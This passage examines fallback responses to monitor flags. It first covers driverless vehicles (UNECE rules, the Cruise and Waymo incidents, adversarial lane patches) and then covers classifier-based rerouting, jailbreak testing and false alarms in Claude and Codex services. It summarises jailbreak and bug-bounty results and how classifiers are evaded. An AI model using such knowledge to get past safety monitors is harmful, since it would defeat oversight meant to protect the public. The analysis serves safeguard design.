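A driverless taxi has no human driver to hand control to. UNECE's vehicle standards forum adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers fully automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also reported the approval. But the regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

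*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, quotes a session report in which Japan's representative explains the new regulation's approach. The drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. This approach lets a manufacturer design a fallback around its own vehicle, but makes fallbacks harder to compare between manufacturers.

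In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a clarification, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), about users who try to switch the automation off. One class of system would begin the handover only if it could establish that the user was available to drive. Without this check, a passenger who pressed the wrong button could switch off a working system and leave the car with no driver.

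### An escape route at every step

Stopping or landing is a safe fallback only if the vehicle can reach a suitable place. The Fallback-Safe MPC design by Sinha and colleagues makes sure of this before anything goes wrong. In model predictive control (MPC), a planner uses a model of the vehicle's motion to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

The design relies on a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without its vision system. For a drone this might be every state in which it sits still on safe ground. Let x be the vehicle's true state, w a disturbance such as wind, and y = g(x) the measurements that still work when vision fails. The recovery policy π chooses a command from y alone, and f gives the state that follows. A set R is a recovery set if

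f(x, π(y), w) is in R, for every x in R and every possible w

So once the vehicle is in the set, it stays there as long as the wind remains within its assumed limits. At each time step, the system does the following.

1. It uses the vision system's estimate to make an ordinary plan for the task.
2. It makes an escape plan that relies only on the measurements y and ends in the recovery set.
3. It calculates every state the vehicle might pass through on the escape plan, allowing for the wind and for normal errors in the vision system. All of them must be safe, and all the possible final states must be in the recovery set.
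4. It gives both plans the same first command and carries out only that command.
5. If the monitor raises a flag at the next step, the vehicle follows the rest of the escape plan. Otherwise the process starts again.

Step 4 makes the handover safe. Because the two plans begin with the same command, the vehicle is already on the escape route when the flag arrives. It can then follow a plan made before the fault instead of planning an escape from a corrupted estimate.

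Designers have to choose how large an error to treat as normal. If they allow large errors, the planner must keep wide margins, and the vehicle moves cautiously even in good conditions. A lower limit lets the vehicle move more freely but makes it take the escape route more often.

### What the guarantee covers

Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle will stay within its safety limits if an escape plan exists at the start and the vision error stays within the normal range until the monitor raises a flag. Because the monitor can miss a fault, the full guarantee is that the vehicle stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 minus the earlier conformal bound on the miss rate. If conditions don't change, a miss limit of 4% and 99 calibration runs with a fault give a guarantee of 95%.

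This figure covers whole runs, even though the monitor checks many similar frames in each one. The researchers calibrate only on the first moment in each run when the error leaves the normal range. A flag at or before that moment is enough for safety, so each run provides one example and the similarity between its frames doesn't matter.

They also show that calibration conditions can match service conditions if the vehicle uses the same planner during calibration, with a supervisor that has access to the true state and triggers the escape plan at the first fault. In theory this keeps the calibration runs safe as well. The true state is always available in a simulator, but a real vehicle would need another accurate way to measure it, at least during calibration.

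The guarantee also requires that the measurements y are always correct, that engineers know how the vehicle moves, and that disturbances stay within known limits. Bad weather that affects only the camera may meet all of these requirements. An attacker who could also falsify the speed sensor's readings would violate the first. One who looks for images with low adversarial scores would make the calibration runs a poor guide to how the system performs in service.

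### A drone over a road and an aircraft on a runway

Sinha and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone whose vision system could fail completely. In the first test, the drone was landing when its position estimate became random. It flew back up into open space when it had the escape plan, but crashed when it used an ordinary planner that assumed vision always worked.

In the second test, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. The planner first kept open an escape to the near side. The drone slowed down as it approached the strip and crossed only when the planner had found a safe route to the far side. A comparison drone flew normally and looked for an escape only after its vision failed, when it was too late to avoid landing in the strip. A vehicle may therefore have to keep an escape route open during normal driving or flying, even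 on trips with no flags, although this slows it somewhat.

The researchers gave the drone a perfect monitor, so these tests provide no evidence about misses or false alarms. The aircraft simulation described earlier used a real monitor. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the runway's centre line, and the fallback was to brake to a stop using wheel speed alone. A vision error of more than 1.3 metres, or of more than 7 degrees in heading, counted as a fault.

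With the total risk limit set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway in the tests. More than 80% of those that stopped would have failed if they had carried on, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. The monitor still raised almost no false alarms, because a stop counts as a false alarm here only if there was no vision fault, and some vision faults would not have taken the aircraft off the runway.

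An unnecessary stop is disruptive in this design, because the system cannot return to normal operation after taking the escape route. The simulation also counts any aircraft stopped on the runway as safe. At a working airport, another aircraft might be about to land there, and a recovery set would have to account for that.

### Slowing down and steering with care

A car can also respond to uncertainty by driving more cautiously. Jiao, Liang and colleagues modified OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system that keeps a car in its lane, in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021). They tested it against patches on the road that looked like ordinary dirt to a driver but could make a car with the unmodified system leave its lane within a second.

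OpenPilot already gives a confidence for each lane line, and the researchers noticed that it dropped sharply as the car approached a patch. They use low confidence as the flag. A second neural network then estimates how uncertain the position of each line is, by combining two sources of error:

σ²_total = σ²_model + σ²_data

The data term covers noise in the image. To get the model term, the system runs the network on the same image 20 times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. The system then moves each lane line inwards by σ_total, which narrows the area that the car can treat as safe.

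The planner blends a cautious path through this area with OpenPilot's usual path. If l and r are the confidences in the left and right lines, the overall confidence is c = l + r − lr, and

new path = (1 − c) × cautious path + c × usual path

The line with less uncertainty has more influence on the cautious path. If both confidences are 0.2, the usual path still has a weight (c) of 0.36. The car also slows down towards a minimum speed, and the system can reuse the most confident result from the last seven frames. The paper's pseudocode seems to have the confidence test the wrong way round, so its text is the better guide for this step.

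In a driving simulator, the team tried 12 combinations of patch position and pattern. The original system drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane. The modified system drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres, 55 to 91% less, and stayed in the lane. In a separate test on recorded highway images, the largest drift fell by about 67%.

A false alarm is much less disruptive with this response than with a full stop, because the car slows down and continues its trip. But the response depends on the suspicious input, since the cautious path comes from the same camera and the seven saved frames cover only 0.35 seconds. One of the patches was 96 metres long, which takes 4.8 seconds to cross at the test speed of 20 metres a second, so the saved frames would soon show the patch too. The attack was also designed for the original OpenPilot, and a patch that misled the car while keeping its confidence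 high would not trigger the cautious mode.

This makes the adaptive response a poor last resort. A system could use it at the first flag, while keeping available a plan to stop without the camera.

### A flag that cancels the brakes

Caution means something different in an emergency braking system, which normally leaves the car alone and where the dangerous decision is whether to brake. Borg, Henriksson, Socha and colleagues (2022) describe one they built, SMIRK, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Radar finds an object ahead, and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then compares the image with the network's training data. If the image differs too much from that data, the system disregards the detection and does not brake.

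Ignoring flagged detections protects against phantom braking. A network trained on a limited set of pedestrians may mistake another upright shape for a person, and the monitor can reject that detection. This approach makes sense in a car with an attentive driver, who can still brake for anything the system ignores.

A false alarm from the monitor can make the system miss a pedestrian whom the network had correctly recognised. As a hypothetical example, suppose the network recognises 95% of pedestrians and the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of those detections. The system then brakes for about 90% of pedestrians, so the share it fails to brake for almost doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. The failure rate could be higher than this average for some people. The monitor is most likely to reject people who look unlike those in the training data, perhaps because they use a wheelchair or are carrying something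 large, and the network may also be least reliable for them.

The same flag should therefore lead to different actions in different functions. In lane centering it can slow the car, but in SMIRK it prevents braking. Without a driver, rejecting the detection would be much harder to justify, since the radar has already found something in the car's path. Gentle braking could be a compromise, provided that the car could still stop if the object turned out to be a person.

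### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

Two failures on public roads show what can happen when a fallback is poorly matched to its situation. Neither began with an adversarial score.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. She suffered serious injuries.

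Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. In findings that Cruise published in January 2024, they concluded that the car pulled over because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to move out of traffic. The software had lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras.

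The pull-over failed the first condition for a fallback because the choice between staying and moving depended on the car's own assessment of the crash, when that assessment was least reliable. The car had already stopped and could have stayed there without locating the woman, but it had to locate her to move safely.

Pulling over is still a sensible response to many minor crashes, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But dragging a person is far worse than blocking a lane until help arrives. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the car should move only when the chance that somebody is underneath or in contact with it is below about 1 in 10,000. When the car has hit a pedestrian and its system can no longer locate them, the chance is far higher.

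In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. It estimated that, without the change, a crash of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing would be unlikely to reveal such a rare fault, so designers need to look for it by checking what each fallback assumes.

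### When every car asks for help

A fallback that works for one car can fail when many cars need it at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that a power cut on 20 December 2025 hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point, and that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

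Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks Waymo to confirm its choice before continuing. According to the company's statement, reposted by CleanTechnica as *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power cut, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

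Such a backlog can grow quickly if the team is sized for ordinary days. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day five requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 40, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait another 15 minutes.

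Each request for help also causes more disruption, on average, when many cars ask at once. A single car that waits for a minute may delay a few drivers, but hundreds of waiting cars can block each other and the roads that other vehicles need. A threshold based on the disruption from one car asking for help would therefore be much too low in a power cut. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School published a commentary that noted robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggested that operators might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

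During the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The company also announced a software update to help the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", and changes to its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

Fewer requests will shorten the queue but also remove some checks. The 7,000 crossings, which Waymo calls successful, are encouraging evidence that the cars can manage. Even if none led to a crash and all were independent, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300 crossings. A person may also have approved some of the crossings, so they don't show how well the cars would do alone.

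If many cars report dark signals in the same area, the operator can also treat the reports as having a common cause and send all the cars one instruction. Each car needs a safe fallback in case no answer arrives, such as parking at the kerb while it still has room to get there. A simulated power cut would show whether the staff and software could handle many cars at once, which tests of one car at a time cannot show.

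The new UN rules may not capture every failure of this kind. In April 2026 SAE International, an engineering standards body, commented on the draft's reporting requirements. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the item on failed fallbacks did not require a report when a car reached the stopped state (a "mitigated risk condition") but stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. A robotaxi stranded in the middle of a street could therefore count as a successful fallback under that item. UNECE's experts amended the fallback and data recording provisions again before the June vote, so the final wording may differ.

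## Fallbacks in language model services

A language model service can stop at any moment without leaving anyone in the path of traffic, so its provider has more fallback options than a carmaker. The provider has to deny help to attackers without making the service too much less useful for everyone else.

### Five responses to a flag

A provider can refuse a flagged request, stop partway through the answer, pause so that the user can edit the request, pass it to a weaker model, or restrict the user's account.

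| Response | What a false alarm costs the user | What a correct flag denies an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The answer, and the time spent rewording the request | The answer, unless a reworded request gets through |
| Stop mid-answer | The rest of the answer, and perhaps a half-finished task | Only the part that has not yet arrived |
| Pause for an edit | A short delay, if a small edit is enough | Very little, because the attacker can edit too |
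| Use a weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models | Whatever only the stronger model can do |
| Restrict the account | All work with the model until access returns | Further attempts from that account |

How much disruption a fallback causes depends on the kind of work. Somebody who asks a single question can reword it in seconds, but an agent that has worked for an hour may leave half-finished changes in a company's code when the provider stops it. A pause works well when a person is at the keyboard, but a program running overnight will wait until somebody comes back in the morning.

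When a language model service flags a request, a less capable model is a reasonable fallback as long as it is actually less useful to an attacker. The weaker model receives the same suspicious request as the stronger one, and sharing an input with the main system would disqualify many fallbacks in a car. Here it matters less, because the provider mainly worries about what a very capable model could do with the request.

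The value of switching models therefore depends heavily on how much less harm the weaker model's answer allows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a refusal harms the user by 1 unit, a weaker answer harms the user by 0.2 units, and an attacker with the stronger model's answer does 10,000 units of harm. If the weaker model's answer allows only 100 units of harm, the provider should switch models once the probability of an attack exceeds about 1 in 50,000, and refuse once it exceeds 1 in 125. If the weaker model's answer allows 5,000 units, the two thresholds become 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 6,250, so switching is the best choice over a much narrower range of probabilities.

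Restricting an account makes most sense against attackers who need many attempts. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute found for an OpenAI coding model. The jailbreak scored 77.8% on a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. A provider that closes the account after a few flags denies the attacker most of those attempts. But an honest user whose work looks like an attack will also trigger repeated flags, so counting them may not distinguish that user from an attacker.

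### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as its main fallback. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, but with more safeguards. Anthropic's launch post said three kinds of request would go to Opus 4.8 instead: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). The user would see a notice each time. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal.

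Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately broad and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because the same skill can help both a medical researcher and somebody planning harm. For example, Mythos 5 did well at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus that carries gene therapies, an ability that could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized a quick and safe release over precise safeguards and hoped to narrow the classifiers as soon as possible.

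In Anthropic's tests, the cybersecurity classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. However, the testers did not try to evade the classifiers, and they had set the system to block flagged requests. The public service instead passes those requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker still gets any help that Opus 4.8 can give and does not refuse.

The company tested evasion separately. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period. These results suggest that getting past the classifiers takes considerable effort, but they don't measure how much the fallback reduces harm.

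### Under 5% of sessions

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. The remaining sessions, under 5%, include both those flagged correctly, such as when a criminal asks for a working exploit, and those flagged by mistake, such as when a student asks a harmless question about toxicology.

If attackers are rare, most of these fallbacks are probably false alarms, in the sense that the request was harmless. Anthropic could reasonably say that the classifier worked as designed when it flagged the toxicology question, because the company wanted it to catch most of biology, but the student still gets the weaker model. A provider that counts only flags outside the intended topics as errors will therefore publish a much lower false alarm rate than one that counts every flagged harmless request.

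The figure is also hard to compare with others because it counts sessions rather than exchanges. If exactly 5% of sessions had at least one fallback, the share of exchanges that triggered one would depend on how many exchanges each session had and how many of those triggered a fallback.

| Sessions and flags | Share of exchanges flagged |
|---|---|
| 50 exchanges, independent flags | 0.10% |
| 10 exchanges, independent flags | 0.51% |
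| Every exchange flagged in the affected sessions | 5% |

Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.05% of queries for an earlier Anthropic model, a hundredth of Fable 5's 5%. Most of that difference could come from the different units, and Fable 5's classifiers also cover more topics, so we can't tell from these figures how much more often Fable 5 interrupts a harmless exchange.

### Benchmarks that fell back

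Independent testers had a very different experience from the average user. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results.

| Test | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
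| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench | 100% |

Benchmark questions come from researchers measuring a model, so few of these flags can have stopped an attacker. But the tests contain far more science and security questions than ordinary use does, so the percentages are a poor guide to what most customers would see. They are a better guide for biologists and security engineers, whose daily work resembles the flagged questions.

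The choice of response changed some scores greatly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI recorded 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. If nothing else differed between the two calculations, Fable 5 refused at least 37% of the questions and Opus 4.8 answered that many correctly, so the fallback gave users correct answers to most of the refused questions.

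The same change lowered the overall score on Vals AI's main index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over many fields can therefore barely change even when the model becomes almost completely unavailable in one of them.

The fallback seems to have reduced performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 on the same tasks. On tasks where some or all of the work went to Opus 4.8 after a flag, the pass rate was 17.6%. The comparison is rough because the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the others. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks fell back, the combined pass rate should be about 21%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%.

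Testers sometimes struggled to tell which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. Customers who used Fable 5 through the API received a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. The 55.56% is therefore closer to the result for a program without a fallback, and the 93.18% is closer to the result for a person using one of Anthropic's apps.

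Some testers also refused to share their questions. Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests and partly to find false alarms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because its private questions would have been kept too.

A benchmark report for a model like this needs at least two scores, one with the fallback and one that counts refusals as failures, along with the share of tasks that triggered the fallback. It also needs a date, because Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time. Researchers would learn more about the model's abilities from a score for the unguarded version, but most customers cannot use that version.

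### Changes since the suspension

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and later restored it. The notices on the launch post do not mention any change to the safeguards. Later documentation shows several changes since June but does not link them to the restoration of access.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1, flagged biology and chemistry requests now go to Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August 2026 and now describes its target as a large fraction of dual-use biology, including virology, toxicology and drug design, whereas in June the target was most requests related to biology or chemistry. The list of visible fallbacks also includes a narrow set of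 frontier language model development tasks that the launch post did not list.

A stronger fallback reduces the harm of a false alarm but gives more help to an attacker whose request was correctly flagged. Anthropic accepts this in biology because it judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. The benefit to honest users is also limited, since the company still does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and tells people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates.

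### Different rules for Opus 5 and 5.5

Anthropic matched the responses more closely to the risk when it released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for both models, shown here beside those for Fable.

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
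| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | No switch; safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers |
| Frontier language model development | An Opus model answers | No switch | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | An Opus model may answer | Anthropic blocks the request | Anthropic blocks the request |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology than Fable 5, so Opus 5 does not switch models on biology requests. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. On both Opus models, users can scan source code for vulnerabilities and build secure software, but a request to generate an exploit or run a penetration test may trigger the fallback. Penetration testers are paid to attack their clients' systems, so the fallback will also affect some legitimate work.

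Anthropic does not explain why it blocks distillation outright on the Opus models. One possible reason is that the attacker wants examples of a model's reasoning to train on, and examples from a slightly weaker model may be almost as useful. An honest user who only wants an explanation can still ask for one.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a common complaint about Fable 5 is its frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions. Opus 5 addresses this by not using fallbacks for biology and chemistry, and it falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity. Its two-stage check, a probe that needs little compute followed by a larger classifier, is the same kind that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

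### Flags that the user did not write

The classifiers on these models check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, connected services and stored memory. An ordinary request to summarise a security report may trigger a flag because the report describes how an attack worked. Loukides's news summariser seems to have had a similar problem.

A false alarm is harder to fix when the trigger is in a file or search result instead of the user's message. Anthropic advises users to edit their message and try again, which works if the trigger is in the message. If it is in a search result, the user may not know which of several pages caused the flag, and rewording the question may bring up the same page. A notice that named the file or page would help an honest user, but it would also help an attacker learn what triggers the classifier.

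After a fallback, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, which they can do at any time. The flagged text may still be in the conversation, however, and trigger the classifier again. Keeping the weaker model prevents an attacker who spreads a harmful task over several messages from losing the stronger model for only one of them.

A false alarm affects more exchanges when the switch to a weaker model lasts for the rest of the conversation. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, flags are independent, and each conversation has 50 exchanges. If the provider switches models only for the flagged exchange, the weaker model handles 0.1% of harmless exchanges. If the switch lasts, the weaker model handles about 2.5%, or 25 times as many. A provider that reports only how often its monitor flags exchanges would therefore leave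 out most of the harmless exchanges that the weaker model handles.

Users can turn automatic switching off. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This is useful when a person would rather reword a question than accept a weaker answer, or when a team needs to know exactly which model wrote each part of its work.

### A different default for programs

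In the API, by contrast, a flagged request goes to another model only if the developer has set up a fallback. This is a sensible default, because a developer may have tested a product with only one model, and a different one could change the product's behaviour or price.

Until the developer sets up a fallback, the API returns a reason for stopping with status code 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded. A program that checks only for error codes could treat an empty or unfinished answer as complete, so developers need to check the reason for stopping as well. They also need to decide in advance what happens to the task. For example, a customer support tool could pass the question to a weaker model, while a tool that edits a database might do better to undo its unfinished changes and alert someone.

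Anthropic's help pages for Fable and Opus give only a ranking of false alarm rates and do not update the June fallback figure of under 5% of sessions. As of September 2026, the rates were lowest in biology, distillation and frontier model development. Anthropic uses this distinction when deciding which blocked requests to charge for. By elimination, cybersecurity has a higher rate.

The low false alarm rate for biology seems inconsistent with the warning that professional biologists should not rely on Fable 5. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic counts a flag on a dual-use biology question as correct even when an honest researcher asked it. If so, biologists could see very frequent fallbacks even though the official false alarm rate is low.

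### The GPT-5.3-Codex episode

OpenAI had already tried switching to a weaker model in February 2026, with less warning to users. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its own safety rules. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out, so it added safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which had weaker cyber abilities.

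On 12 February a paying customer using GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that the model had become much slower and felt different than it had that morning. He turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. His Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), includes part of the log. A later commenter, apparently the same customer, wrote that the problem returned after he verified his identity with OpenAI.

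In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, other users complained of false flags. One quoted a message, apparently from OpenAI, promising that all versions of Codex would notify users when OpenAI had rerouted their requests. The rerouting therefore began before the notices did. When OpenAI wrote its *Cyber Safety* page, only the latest test version of its command-line tool showed the notices, and the other versions were due to follow within days.

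A false alarm does more harm when the service does not notify the user. Users may spend hours looking for a fault in their own code or instructions, have no reason to report the mistake, and cannot move the work to another service. One commenter under a Hacker News post by usefulposter wrote that charging for the weaker model without consent was like theft. Another wrote that OpenAI had fixed a bug that wrongly flagged some users, but OpenAI's page does not mention a bug.

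OpenAI's page does not give the number of affected users. The company wrote only that it expected "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected, which is a forecast about requests. A small share of traffic can still include many people. If a service had a million users with equal traffic and rerouted all requests from 0.1% of them, 1,000 people would lose the model they had chosen.

OpenAI applied the checks to whole accounts, so a flagged user could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for other work too. To get it back, the user had to join Trusted Access for Cyber, a verified-access programme. OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

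A request-level check limits the effect of a false alarm to one request. But it can miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into pieces that look harmless one at a time, since the evidence is in the pattern across requests. A provider could use a request-level classifier to choose the model for each request, and run a separate check with a much higher threshold on the whole account.

OpenAI seems to have moved towards such a mixture. In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a system in which flagged requests went to GPT-5.2 with a notice, and repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything from the account. Users were still reporting false alarms on ordinary work, including one who had been tidying up the interface of his own program and another who was taking part in a machine learning competition.

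Complaints continued in July with GPT-5.6. In a later article, Vaughan (2026) cites a user who called the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work. He concludes that the complaints came disproportionately from security professionals, infrastructure engineers and others whose work uses similar vocabulary. Like the phantom braking complaints, these reports do not give a false alarm rate.

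### Losing access through the API

OpenAI can cut off access to its later cybersecurity models instead of switching to another model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the API rules for GPT-5.6 Cyber, which the company rates High, and GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical. If suspicious activity exceeds a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access, and further requests return an error. Customers who think this is a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

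The restriction can cover a whole organisation. A company that builds a product on the API can avoid this by sending OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users. OpenAI may then restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

The identifiers can greatly reduce the number of harmless users who lose access. Suppose a company has 1,000 harmless users and each has a 0.1% chance a week of wrongly crossing the threshold, independently of the others. With identifiers, one user a week loses access on average. Without them, if one user's activity is enough to restrict the organisation, all 1,000 lose access in about 63% of weeks. The figures are invented, but any product with many users faces the same problem.

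OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI does not give a reason, but a provider that keeps no record has less opportunity to review a pattern of requests later, so it has more reason to act at once. Customers who choose not to have their data retained may therefore see more interruptions.

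### Different thresholds for verified users

A security professional testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it may send nearly identical requests, so no threshold on the text alone can separate them. Vaughan advises developers to explain the defensive purpose of their work in their instructions. An attacker can write the same explanation, so a provider should give it little weight, whereas an identity check is harder to fake.

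Verified access follows from the threshold rule described earlier, because the evidence needed to act depends on the base rate. Suppose one relevant request in 1,000 from the general public is an attack, compared with one in 100,000 from verified professionals. If false alarms and missed attacks do the same harm in both groups, the likelihood ratio needed to justify acting is about 100 times higher for the professionals. Their threshold should be higher still if a false alarm harms them more by interrupting their main work. But a more permissive or capable model does more damage if misused, which lowers the threshold.

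OpenAI's scheme began with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while the company adjusted the classifiers. Individuals could verify their identity online, and businesses could request access for a whole team. By April the scheme had a further level for vetted researchers and organisations, with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. Verified users must still follow OpenAI's usage rules and may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

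Anthropic expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) in October 2026. The program has three levels, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, each with stricter requirements than the last. It now covers Opus 5.5, which it had previously left out, and Mythos 5.1.

A verified account is also a more attractive target for theft, because whoever controls it faces fewer blocks. Anthropic is therefore requiring Defense Access customers to adopt phishing-resistant login methods by 15 December 2026. They must also stop using API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs use to connect. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

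### Privacy, delay and exclusion

Users give up some personal information to get verified access. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer objected to providing government identification and a selfie video when he already paid $2,400 a year. Under its programme, Anthropic must retain customers' data to look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations, and by default its staff must be able to review automated flags. A security firm that has promised its clients not to share such data would have to choose between keeping that promise and using the better model.

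Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, and access to Mythos through another company's cloud service takes about five more. That may be acceptable for a planned security review, but it is far too slow for a company that has just discovered a break-in. Security teams therefore have to apply before they need access, which many small organisations without security staff will not think to do.

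The schemes also exclude some honest users. Individuals, including independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, can get only Anthropic's Defense Access, and only on a paid plan. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews each new organisation together with the US government. These rules reduce the chance that a dangerous capability spreads, but some capable defenders may be unable to qualify because of the country they are in.

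Verification may also fail to remove false alarms. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* relays reports from April 2026 that Anthropic's safeguards failed to recognise approved exemptions when customers used the API. Anthropic now instructs blocked members to check that their administrator has given them access and that the work falls within their level. OpenAI similarly requires a workspace owner to enable the access for Codex users. A provider should therefore test the whole process, from approval to answer, with a verified account and ordinary security work before counting verification as a remedy for false alarms.

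## Telling the user

Users who learn that a monitor has flagged something usually learn it from a notice. Some notices are requests for the user to act, for example by taking the wheel or approving a payment. Others only explain what the system has already done, such as passing a query to a weaker model. A request to take the wheel is useless if it arrives a few seconds late, whereas an explanation can still help.

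A person who has to act needs enough time, a clear task and information that the machine lacks. Designers can easily overlook the need for extra information. If the person has only the information the machine has, asking them adds a delay and shifts the blame to them without improving the decision.

### Asking a driver to read a sign

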